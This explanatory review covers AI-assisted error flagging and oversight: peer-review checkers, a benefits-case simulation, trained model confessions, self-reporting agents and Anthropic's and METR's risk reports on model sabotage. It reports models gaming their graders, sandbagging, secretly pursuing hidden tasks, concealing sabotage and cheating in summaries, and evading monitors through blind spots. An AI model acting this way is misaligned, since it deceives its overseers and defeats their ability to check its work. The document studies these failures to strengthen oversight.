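Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This warning is general, but it covers a class of actions that a developer can recognise. Users can also turn such a warning into prompts by writing a rule that makes Claude Code ask before running a particular command, such as one that publishes code. The rule applies even in auto mode.

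A rule like this does not rely on the classifier to judge what the user agreed to, so it can cover the ambiguous cases that the classifier handles badly. It also produces far fewer prompts than asking about every action. But it flags every command of that type, good or bad, and Yan's participants approved most of the unwanted actions that their own rules flagged. It can also miss an action that the agent carries out in another way. In AmPermBench, a rule about the command for cancelling jobs would not have stopped an agent that edited the list of jobs instead, unless the user had also protected that file.

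## Checking documents with AI

A reviewer can check a flag on a document by comparing it with the text. An agent's command is harder to check, because the developer approving it often can't tell what it will do until it runs. Researchers have tested document flags on scientific papers and peer reviews, and have simulated them for food-benefit applications.

### Factual errors in peer reviews

Before a conference or journal accepts a paper, other researchers review it, and their comments sometimes misstate what the paper contains. In *PremiseCheck*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to find these comments. They reused expert judgments of 9,267 comments on 217 papers, and said a comment contained a factual error if it made a claim about the paper that the paper did not support. Of 6,466 comments on papers about natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human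 language, 308 (4.8%) contained a factual error. The share was 2.5% for comments on papers in the natural sciences.

Their system, PremiseCheck, works in three steps:

1. A large language model rewrites the comment as one to six plain statements, called premises, without seeing the paper. It includes premises that the reviewer only implied. For example, the question "Did the authors test other models?" implies that the paper does not test any.
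2. A much cheaper model, which produces only probabilities, reads the paper and estimates how likely each premise is to be true.
3. The comment gets the score of its least likely premise, because one false premise is enough to make it wrong.

In PremiseCheck, only the cheap model has to read the whole paper. On the language-processing papers, PremiseCheck could match the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for about a quarter of the cost.

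Among the 5% of comments that PremiseCheck rated most suspicious, errors were two to three times as common as in a random sample. About 10% to 14% of these flags would therefore be correct, slightly better than the 8.3% in the earlier worked example. Someone who checked only these comments would catch about 10% to 15% of all errors.

Song and colleagues also simulated a reader who checks the three most suspicious comments on each paper. When a paper had at least one mistaken comment, this reader would find one 40% of the time with PremiseCheck and 29% of the time with GPT-5.5 judging the comments directly.

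The two systems scored almost equally on a measure that covers the whole ranking. PremiseCheck rated a mistaken comment as more suspicious than a correct one 69% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 68% of the time. The systems differed more at the top of the ranking, which is the only part that matters to a reader with time for three comments.

### Why it helps to name the false premise

A review comment often combines several claims. If software flags only the comment, the reader has to work out which claim is doubtful and may have to reread much of the paper. PremiseCheck also shows the premise that the paper seems to contradict, so the reader has one claim to check. In one case, a reviewer complained that a paper did not summarise its takeaways. PremiseCheck gave that premise a 4% chance of being true, and the authors replied that each experiment section ended with such a summary. An editor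 could check this by reading the ends of those sections.

Naming the disputed premise also helps readers dismiss a false flag faster. Another reviewer wrote that a paper's first section did not cite CLIP, an AI model that links images and text. The reviewer was right, but PremiseCheck flagged the comment, probably because the paper cites CLIP in its fourth section. A reader who knows which premise was flagged can see the error by checking the first section.

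But the premise itself can be wrong. Song and colleagues examined 50 correct comments that PremiseCheck had flagged on language-processing papers. They traced 29 of these false flags to the rewriting step, where the language model had added a claim, made the reviewer's claim vaguer or applied it to the wrong thing. Readers therefore need to compare the premise with the reviewer's words before they look at the paper.

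PremiseCheck is also not designed to find errors of judgment, which can make a comment wrong even when it misstates no facts. Song and colleagues looked at 178 comments on natural-science papers that experts had judged incorrect, with reasons. They classed 65 as factual errors and 92 as errors of judgment, such as an unreasonable request.

The flagging simulation had no human participants, so it did not measure how much time naming a premise saves readers or whether they reach the right decision.

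### False flags from AI reviewers

AI can also review the papers themselves. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) inserted 357 errors into copies of 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors involved citations, numbers, mathematics or general issues, such as an abstract that contradicted the rest of the paper. Twelve AI reviewers checked these copies and also the original papers, which let the researchers count false flags.

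For most of the AI reviewers, fewer than 10% of flags on the original papers were clearly false, but the rate varied widely by type of flag. Across the stronger systems, 30% of mathematics flags in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning were false, compared with 3% of flags about general issues.

An author who receives a review from one of these systems should therefore check that a mathematics flag is correct before changing an equation. A flag's type serves as a general warning about how reliable the flag is, and using it takes no extra work because the reader can see the type at once.

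The figures for mathematics are less certain than they look. Zubeldia and colleagues judged whether those flags were right using part of the software in Skepthical, their own AI reviewer and one of the twelve under test. AI models judged the flags about general issues and often disagreed with one another. A human checked some of the judgments about inserted errors, but none about false flags.

The AI reviewers also missed some types of error more than others. In astrophysics, Skepthical found 47% of the citation errors, and no other system found more than 27%. Skepthical has to download cited papers and compare them with the claims. Anthropic's Claude Code could also download papers, but never did. A lack of citation flags from most of these systems is therefore weak evidence that the citations are correct.

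### Telling an AI reviewer what to look for

In the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, describing an AI's weaknesses to human reviewers did little to improve their overall accuracy. General instructions can have a larger effect on an AI reviewer. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, inserted 145 errors into 55 papers submitted to a machine learning conference and had two AI models review them. The models found 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review, and 22.2% when also told to cross-check the paper, for example by comparing numbers in the abstract with those in the tables.

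The instruction nearly doubled detection, but the models still missed 78% of the errors. Both models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, were older and had freely available weights. Alharbi did not report how many false flags they raised, so it is unclear whether the instruction made them better at recognising errors or only made them flag more often. There is some reason to suspect false flags, because when models received only a paper's text, half of their reviews described figures they had not seen.

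Zubeldia and colleagues measured both effects with three sets of instructions. The shortest was a one-sentence request for a referee report. The second, at 471 words, listed four kinds of error to look for, with brief examples. The longest, at nearly 6,000 words, also gave detailed directions for finding such errors. The table shows the results for astrophysics.

| Model | One sentence | List of error types | Detailed directions |
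|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% of errors found, 1% of flags false | 53% found, 19% false | 53% found, 5% false |
| GPT-5.5 | 61% found, 9% false | 69% found, 17% false | 61% found, 3% false |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% found, 7% false | 21% found, 27% false | 37% found, 6% false |

In astrophysics, the list helped every model find more errors, but it also increased the share of flags that were false. The same happened in machine learning, and in both fields with Claude Code. Most of the additional false flags in astrophysics concerned mathematics.

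Detailed directions lowered the share of false flags again in astrophysics, but GPT-5.5 then found no more errors than it had with a one-sentence instruction. In machine learning, detailed directions did not consistently reduce false flags compared with the list. An organisation that writes instructions for an AI reviewer therefore needs to test them on sound documents as well as faulty ones.

The share of false flags can also rise when their number falls. With detailed directions, GPT-5.5 raised nine false flags on the machine learning papers instead of 12. But its total flags fell from 131 to 69, so the false share rose from 9% to 13%.

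### Telling an AI reviewer how often errors occur

Another kind of general warning gives the reviewer an error rate. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested this on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model reviewed short briefs that another AI had drafted, each with nine financial figures from three companies' official filings. Some briefs contained one wrong figure, which Lijo had inserted. The model could look up one figure at a time, so checking a whole brief took nine lookups.

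Under the instructions, each lookup took three minutes and letting an error through lost ten hours. Checking all nine figures therefore took 27 minutes, while checking none lost an average of 600 minutes multiplied by the share of briefs with an error. The two times are equal when 4.5% of briefs contain an error.

In 120 reviews, Lijo told the model the true error rate. The model checked either all nine figures or none in 96% of them. It checked none in about three-quarters of reviews when the rate was 2%, and it always checked all nine when the rate was 10% or more. In most cases it evidently compared the two costs.

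A partial check could have saved more time than a full one. In a separate test that limited the number of lookups, the model caught 32% of the errors with a single lookup, because it was fairly good at guessing which figure was wrong. If 5% of briefs contain an error, one lookup prevents 9.6 minutes of expected damage (0.32 × 0.05 × 600) and takes three minutes, so it saves 6.6 minutes. Checking everything prevents 30 minutes of expected damage but takes 27, so it saves only three.

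The model's reliance on the stated error rate did more harm when that rate was wrong. Lijo gave it 40 briefs with a true error rate of 30%. When Lijo told it the true rate, it let no errors through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews and let a wrong figure through in nine. The false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief, but the missed errors lost an average of 135 minutes per brief under the time penalty set in the instructions.

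Warning the model to treat the stated error rate as unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing. Lijo cites a study of AI code review in which removing misleading information restored error detection, while warning about it did not. Leaving a doubtful error rate out of the instructions may therefore be safer than including it with a caution. The experiment covered one model and one task, and people might respond differently.

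### Noticing an error and correcting it

Finding an error helps only if someone corrects it. In Lijo's experiment, the model corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it had looked up a line that exposed the error. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested an AI that rates teaching videos and found that human experts were more reluctant to change their work.

Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, recorded how far they agreed with each score, and could revise their own. The researchers had secretly changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, which left 26 usable planted errors.

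The experts clearly disagreed with the planted errors 44% of the time and with correct AI scores 10% of the time, so they noticed many of the errors. But they revised only 21% of their own ratings when the AI score was a planted error, and 17% when it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad AI score without changing their ratings.

People can notice an error without correcting it, but this study is weak evidence that they do. The planted errors were in the AI's scores, and the experts had already given their own ratings, so an expert who noticed a bad AI score and kept their own sound rating had nothing to correct.

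Experts' responses to the AI's genuine scores are better evidence of whether they use its help. After they saw these scores, their average error against the reference ratings fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. Some of this improvement may have come from rating the videos a second time, since no group rated them twice without AI. In addition, a researcher who had seen the AI's comments set the reference ratings, and the improvement was smaller against references based only on the experts' first ratings.

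### Food-benefit cases: a simulation of flags and ordinary review

In a benefits office, a reviewer who confirms an error has to return the case to the caseworker for correction. Chohlas-Wood simulated this process in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), using the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the United States buy food. From October 2027, states whose overpayments and underpayments add up to 6% or more of total benefits will have to cover part of the cost of benefits. Some states could owe hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

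One way to reduce errors is to have an experienced worker review cases before the state pays. The simulation used government records of real payment errors to compare three ways of directing this work:

- **Ordinary review, ranked by risk.** A statistical model ranks cases by how likely they are to contain an error. Reviewers start at the top and search chosen parts of each case, such as earned income.
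- **AI flags alone.** A language model compares the documents in every case with the caseworker's entries and flags specific discrepancies.
- **Both.** Reviewers check all the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases. They then carry out ordinary reviews of cases that have no flags.

The AI flags were hypothetical. Chohlas-Wood assumed that AI would flag 80% of the errors that leave a trace in the documents, that 80% of its flags would be right, and that reviewers would correct 80% of the real errors it flagged. Checking a flag would take five minutes. An ordinary check of one part of a case would take ten minutes and have a 50% chance of correcting any errors there.

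The AI can flag a wage that a caseworker copied incorrectly from a payslip, but it can't flag income from a job that the applicant never mentioned. Ordinary review is meant to catch these hidden errors. Suppose 100 cases each contain one error, 60 of them visible in the documents and 40 hidden, and the AI raises no false flags. The AI flags 48 of the visible errors, and reviewers correct about 38 of those. Ordinary review of the other 52 cases corrects 26 errors (20 hidden ones and six visible ones that the AI missed). The combination corrects about 64 errors, compared with 38 for flags alone and 50 for ordinary review of every case.

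In the full simulation, 27 jurisdictions (26 states and the District of Columbia) started at or above the 6% threshold. The table shows how many of these each method brought below the threshold, first under the main assumptions and then with one assumption changed at a time.

| Assumptions | AI flags alone | Ordinary review, ranked by risk | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | 19 | 25 | 26 |
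| AI can detect fewer kinds of error | 14 | 25 | 25 |
| AI can also detect unreported information | 27 | 25 | 27 |
| Reviewers correct 60% of real flagged errors | 17 | 25 | 24 |

Ordinary review alone reached almost as many jurisdictions as the combination, but typically took about seven times as much of reviewers' time. Under the main assumptions, reviewers correct one error for about every eight minutes they spend on flags. If one ordinary check in ten covers a part of a case with an error, they correct one error for every 200 minutes of ordinary review.

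Much of this advantage comes from the assumption that 80% of flags are right. If only 10% were right, as with PremiseCheck's most suspicious comments, reviewers would need about an hour of checking for each correction. Chohlas-Wood varied many assumptions but did not test lowering only the share of correct flags.

One weakness of the combination is that reviewers do not search flagged cases for other errors. They may dismiss a false flag about rent and never look for undisclosed income in the same case. This is one reason the combination did not bring the District of Columbia below the threshold. When Chohlas-Wood also let reviewers search the unflagged parts of flagged cases, all 27 jurisdictions got below 6%, but usually at a higher cost.

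The simulation also assumes that ordinary reviewers correct half the errors in the parts of a case they check, including errors from income the applicant never reported. That may be optimistic for a ten-minute check. If the documents contain no trace of a job, a person reading them is no more likely than the AI to discover it, and would have to contact the household or check other records. If ordinary reviewers could not find hidden errors, the combination in the example would correct about 44 errors instead of 64, only six more than flags alone.

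## AI systems that report on their own outputs

In the food-benefit simulation, the AI could flag only errors that left a trace in the documents. An AI that flags its own work may also be able to use information about how it produced that work, such as a guessed figure or a skipped step that the finished output doesn't show. Developers have tried training models to report such problems after an answer and while an agent is still working.

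### Inside information and leniency

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (2026), Barak, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI explain why a self-report might work better than an outside monitor. A language model that writes a report right after its answer can still draw on the internal calculations behind that answer, including any it never put into words. An outside monitor sees only the output and, at most, the model's written reasoning. Barak and colleagues have not yet measured how much this access improves the reports.

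Models also tend to rate their own work too generously. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate actions such as code changes. In one test, a model rated working code above faulty code 99% of the time when it saw the code in a new conversation, 92% when it was asked for the rating in a follow-up message, and 89% when it rated the code in the same response that produced it. The drop to 89% occurred mainly because the model overrated faulty code.

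The model judged the code more leniently because the code appeared in its own earlier turn. Telling the model that it had written the code made little difference if the code appeared in a new conversation. More reasoning did not consistently reduce the leniency, which Khullar and colleagues note can occur without the model trying to deceive anyone.

A developer could easily overlook the problem, because when the researchers tested ratings of code that a different model had written, accuracy stayed at 99% even in the formats that had caused leniency. A test of self-reports therefore needs to use the model's own mistakes.

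When an AI system reviews its own output in a new conversation, most of its leniency toward that output disappears, but it also loses access to its original calculations. OpenAI's "confessions" method keeps the original conversation and relies on training to make the reports honest.

### How confessions work

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to produce a second output, called a confession. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgments.

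During training, one reward scores the main answer on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and style. A separate reward scores the confession only on whether it is complete and accurate. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers trained the model on confessions 25% of the time and on ordinary tasks the rest of the time.

The model's answer and its confession are rewarded separately, so admitting a fault does not lower the reward for the answer. Suppose the model earns a full point for an answer by tricking the program that scores it. If it admits the trick, it keeps that point and can earn another for an honest confession. If a single reward covered both outputs, the model could lose the first point by admitting the trick.

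Another AI model judges the confessions without an answer key, so it might accept a false one. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty can still be the better strategy. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the scorer, so trying to fool the scorer earns a higher reward on average. If a false confession would fool its judge half the time, an honest one earns more as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. That should be easy when the model can point to exactly what it did wrong.

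OpenAI tested this argument with a judge that was bad at counting words. The model had to write sentences of particular lengths, and it learned to trick the judge by adding false word counts after them. The judge became worse at detecting bad answers as training went on. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

A person reviewing the text would benefit in the same way, because the confession identifies the instruction the model broke and the reviewer only has to count the words in a sentence or two. PremiseCheck helps similarly by naming the disputed claim in a peer review.

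### How many violations go unreported

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke violations and reported that it broke an instruction without confessing 4.4% of the time on average. This is a share of all outputs, so it does not show what share of violations the model confessed. The model would have failed to confess about 9% of its violations if it broke instructions in half of its outputs, or 44% if it did so in a tenth of them.

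Results varied by type of misbehaviour. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research paper, reports that the model confessed to at least half of its violations in 11 of 12 tests. The tests covered following instructions, resisting attempts to bypass safety rules, giving accurate answers and handling an impossible programming task. The summary gives more detail on the five tests of hallucination, in which a model states something false as fact.

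| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

These shares add up to 95.3%, so they leave out a few answers. Among the answers they cover, the model confessed to 93% of its hallucinations but also falsely confessed to hallucinating in 21% of its sound answers. About 78% of its confessions were correct, largely because hallucinations were common in these tests.

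If 0.5% of outputs were bad, as in the earlier example, the same rates would produce about 47 true confessions and 2,058 false ones among 10,000 outputs. A reviewer who checked 300 of the outputs with confessions would find about seven bad ones, compared with nine from the general warning and 25 from the flags in that example. False confessions may be rarer in ordinary use, because the tests asked about obscure facts, and a model may have good reason to be unsure of an obscure answer that turns out to be right.

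Barak and colleagues compared the model's confessions before and after a newer version of the training. The training had the most effect when the model had behaved badly, making it much more likely to state that it had broken an instruction. Even before training, the model rarely confessed to bad behaviour when it had behaved well.

Telling a model to report problems can produce many false reports. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), researchers told models to report any hints in the questions they received. The models reported every hint in the main experiment, but they also reported hints in 150 of the 220 trials without hints (68%). If half the questions had hints, about 59% of these reports would be right. Other wordings avoided this problem, but even the best one got models to acknowledge only 39.5% of hints.

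### Errors a model hides and errors it misses

The model added false word counts to its main answer, hiding a failure that it then admitted in its confession. Separate rewards for the answer and the confession are meant for cases like this, in which the model has the information and lacks only the incentive to report it.

A model can't report a mistake it has not noticed. OpenAI found that almost all unreported violations came from confusion, where either the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made an error. ML Safety Newsletter attributes all the observed cases to confusion, but that is hard to establish from the outside, since a model that concealed a violation well could look confused.

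Self-reports miss errors that the model itself fails to detect. If a model has learned a wrong drug dose, it may give that dose and then report that its answer is accurate. A reviewer who checks only the answers in which the model admits a problem would miss the error, but a monitor that compares each dose with a medical database could catch it. Self-reports are probably more useful for guesses, skipped steps and deliberate shortcuts.

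A confession can also be honest but incomplete. Barak and colleagues point out that a model may answer the questions people ask but leave out problems nobody thought to ask about. In one test, the newer training seemed to make confessions worse at revealing sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The researchers read these confessions and found that the model usually admitted giving wrong answers without saying it had done so to get a low score. A reviewer would learn that the answers were wrong but could mistake deliberate errors for lack of ability.

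A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning may pick up some of what a confession leaves out. When Barak and colleagues gave a monitor confessions in place of this reasoning or alongside it, the results were mixed, and in many cases the monitor did worse with confessions. The tests were mostly about whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, which confessions are not designed to report. Confessions also work when a model writes no reasoning for a monitor to read.

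### Training agents to call a reporting tool

An agent can also report a problem while it is still working. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior* (2026), Lee, Chen and Korbak trained three models to call a tool named "report_scheming" whenever they secretly did something against the user's interests.

The researchers trained the models by imitation instead of rewarding honesty. They created 45 artificial work environments and instructed agents to pursue a hidden task alongside the user's task. A labeller with the full instructions identified each action that served the hidden task, and the researchers inserted a call to the reporting tool beside it. They then trained each model on about 400 pairs of examples. They aimed to make the model report habitually after misbehaving, without changing its goals or making it more honest in general.

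The researchers tested the models in 15 new environments, where the agents typically took about twice as many steps as in training. The table shows how often an agent completed the hidden task without detection.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 9% |

The figures combine how often the hidden task succeeded with how often it escaped detection. GPT-4.1's success rate stayed about the same after the training, so nearly all of the fall came from the reports, which exposed roughly nine in ten of the successful attempts.

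Lee and colleagues compared the reports with outside monitors, including GPT-4.1 itself. They set the monitors' cutoff so that 5% of harmless runs triggered an alarm. Self-reports missed fewer successful attempts, even when the monitor could read the agent's private reasoning or had trained on the same examples. The monitors' performance also varied two to three times as much from task to task as that of self-reports. Monitors did about as well as self-reports, or better, when a single action looked suspicious, but worse when each action looked normal on its own.

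The false positive rates differed even more. The monitors' rate was 5%, while the researchers saw almost no false self-reports. That is a large advantage when misbehaviour is rare, but ruling out a false positive rate as high as 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless runs with no false reports.

The two methods also caught different attempts. The strong monitors missed 38% to 46% of the attempts that self-reports revealed. The researchers then had GPT-5 repeatedly rewrite the agents' instructions to defeat each defence. No defence fully withstood this on its own. Combining self-reports with monitoring left the fewest attempts undetected, because instructions that defeated one tended not to defeat the other. The people in Anthropic's tester study, by contrast, added almost nothing to the classifier.

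Reporting also had fewer side effects than training a model to ignore harmful hidden instructions, an alternative that Lee and colleagues tested. That training cut the share of harmless system instructions the model followed from 97% to 4%. A model that reports its misbehaviour still misbehaves, though, so someone has to act on the report.

An agent can call the tool before it finishes its work, whereas a confession comes afterward, in response to an extra question. That question presses the agent to answer, but nothing prompts it to call the tool.

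### When concealment pays

The main objection to both methods is that honesty may last only while it is rewarded or has no downside. The argument for confessions depends on a judge being more likely to accept an honest admission than a false denial. This is plausible for an obvious trick, but for a subtle fault the judge might accept a false denial 99% of the time and misunderstand an honest explanation 10% of the time. The false denial would then earn more reward, and so might a confession that admits a trivial mistake and omits the serious one.

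*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) shows that such reports can depend heavily on the reward used in training. It tracked how often small models flagged buggy code as they were trained. One model initially flagged 66% of buggy code and accepted 80% of correct code. With some reward settings, it stopped flagging anything within 30 training steps. With another, it flagged 93% of buggy code but accepted only 45% of correct code. With a setting in between, it flagged 74% of buggy code and still accepted 79% of correct code.

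A model may also behave honestly only because it expects a reward for honesty. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers gave versions of a model in OpenAI's o3 line opposite beliefs about what their grader rewarded. A late version broke explicit promises 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and far more often when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. The experiment did not test confessions, but a model like this might confess only when it expects someone to score the confession.

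Barak and colleagues reply that honesty is the "path of least resistance", because telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a lie that will stand up to checking. They also propose adding confessions to all of a model's reinforcement learning, not only to special safety tests, so that the model does not learn to confess only in situations that look like tests. They can do this because the judge needs no answer key. This training would make honesty more of a habit, but it would not help with faults that the judge cannot recognise even after an honest explanation.

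Lee and colleagues rely more directly on habit, arguing that a strong tendency to call the tool after misbehaving will be hard for a model to suppress. They report that models trained only on misbehaviour they were told to carry out also reported misbehaviour nobody had asked for, and did so more reliably with more training examples. However, this training never penalised a report. If developers later rewarded the same agent for finishing its tasks, and its reports led people to stop those tasks, the reward would discourage reporting.

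The ML Safety Newsletter warns that confessions could likewise lose their value if developers use them to train away bad behaviour, because a model can avoid the penalty by behaving better or by confessing less. *Split Personality Training* (2026) keeps training for honest reporting more separate from the model's other training. It trains added weights to report honestly and switches them off while the model does its ordinary work, so this training can't change the main model.

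### Omissions by newer models

The models in these experiments date from 2025, but evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 suggest that a newer model's ordinary account of its work can still leave out what a reviewer most needs to know. According to Forkast, a news site, the UK AI Security Institute found that the model's summaries for users often omitted or played down cheating that it had explicitly identified as such in its private reasoning. In 76% of the cases where it continued an act of sabotage, it reasoned about the sabotage but did not disclose it. These accounts were not confessions rewarded separately for honesty, so they do not show whether confession training would have helped.

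METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, also noted that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour. It was somewhat reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught relevant incidents, and it credited the company for not training the model to change its written reasoning. In this case, monitoring outside the model revealed what the model had left out.

### From single reports to a general warning

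A reviewer might hope to skip a model's reports on individual outputs and ask it where it tends to go wrong. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this on 12 AI model versions, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. They used nine sets of tests to measure behaviours such as giving up a correct answer when a user objects. They then asked each model to predict its own rates of these behaviours in different situations.

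The models' predictions of their own behaviour were almost useless, with an average correlation of 0.04 between predicted and actual rates, where 1 is perfect. Showing a model the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking what AI agents in general would do worked just as well (0.28). The models also predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general. The average measured behaviour of other models was a much better predictor (0.53).

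Special training can make a model's description of itself more informative. In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues created hundreds of versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known habit, such as adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained one small set of extra weights, the adapter, to make each version describe its habit. With the adapter attached, 50 of 56 other models with hidden habits described theirs correctly at least once.

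One test did something close to adding up many self-reports. It used nine models with a hidden habit unlike those in the training set, and a single answer revealed the habit only 7% to 28% of the time. The researchers asked each model a fixed set of questions, and a program merged the answers into a ranked list of the five most likely habits. The list included the real habit 58% of the time, but the other four entries could be false warnings.

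False self-descriptions are a problem for any such summary. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B was asked about four habits that nobody had trained into it, and it confessed to each in 17.5% to 20% of its answers. Two newer Qwen models did so at most 2.5% of the time. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a model with no implanted habit invented specific bad goals, and the details depended largely on the question. Anyone who collects self-descriptions therefore needs to ask a model known not to have the habit the same questions. When Shenoy and colleagues did this for sandbagging, models trained to underperform reported it in 33% of answers, and other models reported it in 16%.

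An organisation could instead count a model's confessions about real outputs and compare the totals for different kinds of task. Because some confessions are false and some errors go unreported, it would have to correct the totals:

estimated share of bad outputs = (share with a confession − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Suppose the rates from the hallucination tests apply, with 93% sensitivity and a 21% false positive rate. If a model confesses on 40% of its law answers and 25% of its history answers, the formula gives error rates of about 27% for law and 6% for history. A reviewer would have good reason to start with law, even though many of the confessions would be false. The estimates are reliable only if the sensitivity and false positive rate are the same for both subjects, so someone would have to check a sample of answers in each, including answers without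 confessions.

Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the follow-up by Barak and colleagues reports a general warning built this way. OpenAI did publish *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* in September 2026, with reports of six incidents. *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) describes these as cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data. Such reports can alert reviewers to a kind of failure, but six selected cases can't show how common it is.

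If an organisation did collect confessions, it might do better to have a different model write the warning. Blandfort and Pawar gave models records of their own measured behaviour and asked them to predict how they would behave in other situations. The correlation between these predictions and the models' actual behaviour was 0.19, compared with 0.28 when a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, made predictions from the same records.

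## When the overseen system may avoid being flagged

Most of the errors in the cases so far did not depend on what the flagger could detect. A tumour's location, for example, does not change because software has learned to mark mammograms. The clearest exceptions were attacks on computer networks, some of which set off no alerts. An AI system could also come to err mainly where no flag appears. It might pursue a goal that its developers would reject and conceal what it does, or its training might have rewarded errors that nobody flagged.

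### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic uses its own models heavily in its internal work, and in 2026 it published two reports on whether they could cause a catastrophe. The February *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models as "very low but not negligible". The August *Risk Report* (2026) raised the rating to "low". It covers the period up to 15 July and includes Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable model, called Model 2, that Anthropic keeps for internal use.

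These reports are general warnings about whole models. The August report concerns "misalignment", and the blogger thezvi (2026) quotes its definition in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A computation inside a model is misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable, or contrary to the principles Anthropic has set for the model. The computation need not be observable, so a report can warn of misalignment that no monitor could flag.

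The two ratings cover slightly different threats. In February, the threat included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. According to thezvi, the August report excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code, so the rating rose even though the threat was defined more narrowly.

The flags come from internal monitoring. Some of it is asynchronous, meaning that software examines records of an agent's actions after they happen. Other measures, including classifiers, sandboxes and reviews of proposed code changes, can stop an action before it happens.

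Anthropic divides the risk into three parts: misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that would show across a broad range of situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in some. For each part:

risk = chance that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nothing prevents

Monitoring mainly affects the last factor. Anthropic argues that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the first and third parts. One of its main reasons, as thezvi summarises it, is that a model would have to think about sabotage a great deal to succeed even once, so monitors would eventually catch it.

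That argument is strong if each step carries its own risk of discovery. Suppose a plan takes 30 steps and monitors have a 10% chance of noticing each one, independently of the others. The chance that they notice none is 0.9^30, or about 4%. But if a single blind spot covers all 30 steps, monitors are no more likely to notice a long plan than a short one.

### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

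Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed these arguments for METR. They worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

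The reason for a low rating matters as much as the rating. If a model can't carry out a long, complex plan, that limits the damage it can do whether or not anyone is monitoring it. A clean monitoring record is harder to interpret, because a model that misbehaved only where monitors couldn't see would have the same record as a well-behaved one.

Anthropic's own argument also depends heavily on the models' limited capabilities. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", because they did badly on tests of whether they could reason without writing it down and whether they could disguise their actions. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. He thinks the claim is probably true for now, but notes that a model with strong covert capabilities might also recognise when it was being tested,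 which would make the tests less reliable.

An argument from limited capability also has to be made again for each new model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk of rogue deployments, in which AI agents run without their developer's permission, at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. Anthropic's February report called serious sabotage very unlikely in a hypothetical case where models could not reliably do complex technical work and people reviewed what they did, but "highly plausible" in one where models routinely did such work with very little oversight. As developers hand more work to models, a low risk rating has to depend more on monitoring and on the models' goals.

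### Doubts about the monitoring

Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They based this on examples that were in the internal report but that Anthropic left out of the public one, so outside readers cannot judge how serious the examples are.

Some public information suggests the same. In April, Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview to clarify that testers had tried to defeat only one key component of the monitoring system. Such a test can't show what happens to actions that never reach that component. The August report also disclosed a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources had run unrestricted and unmonitored.

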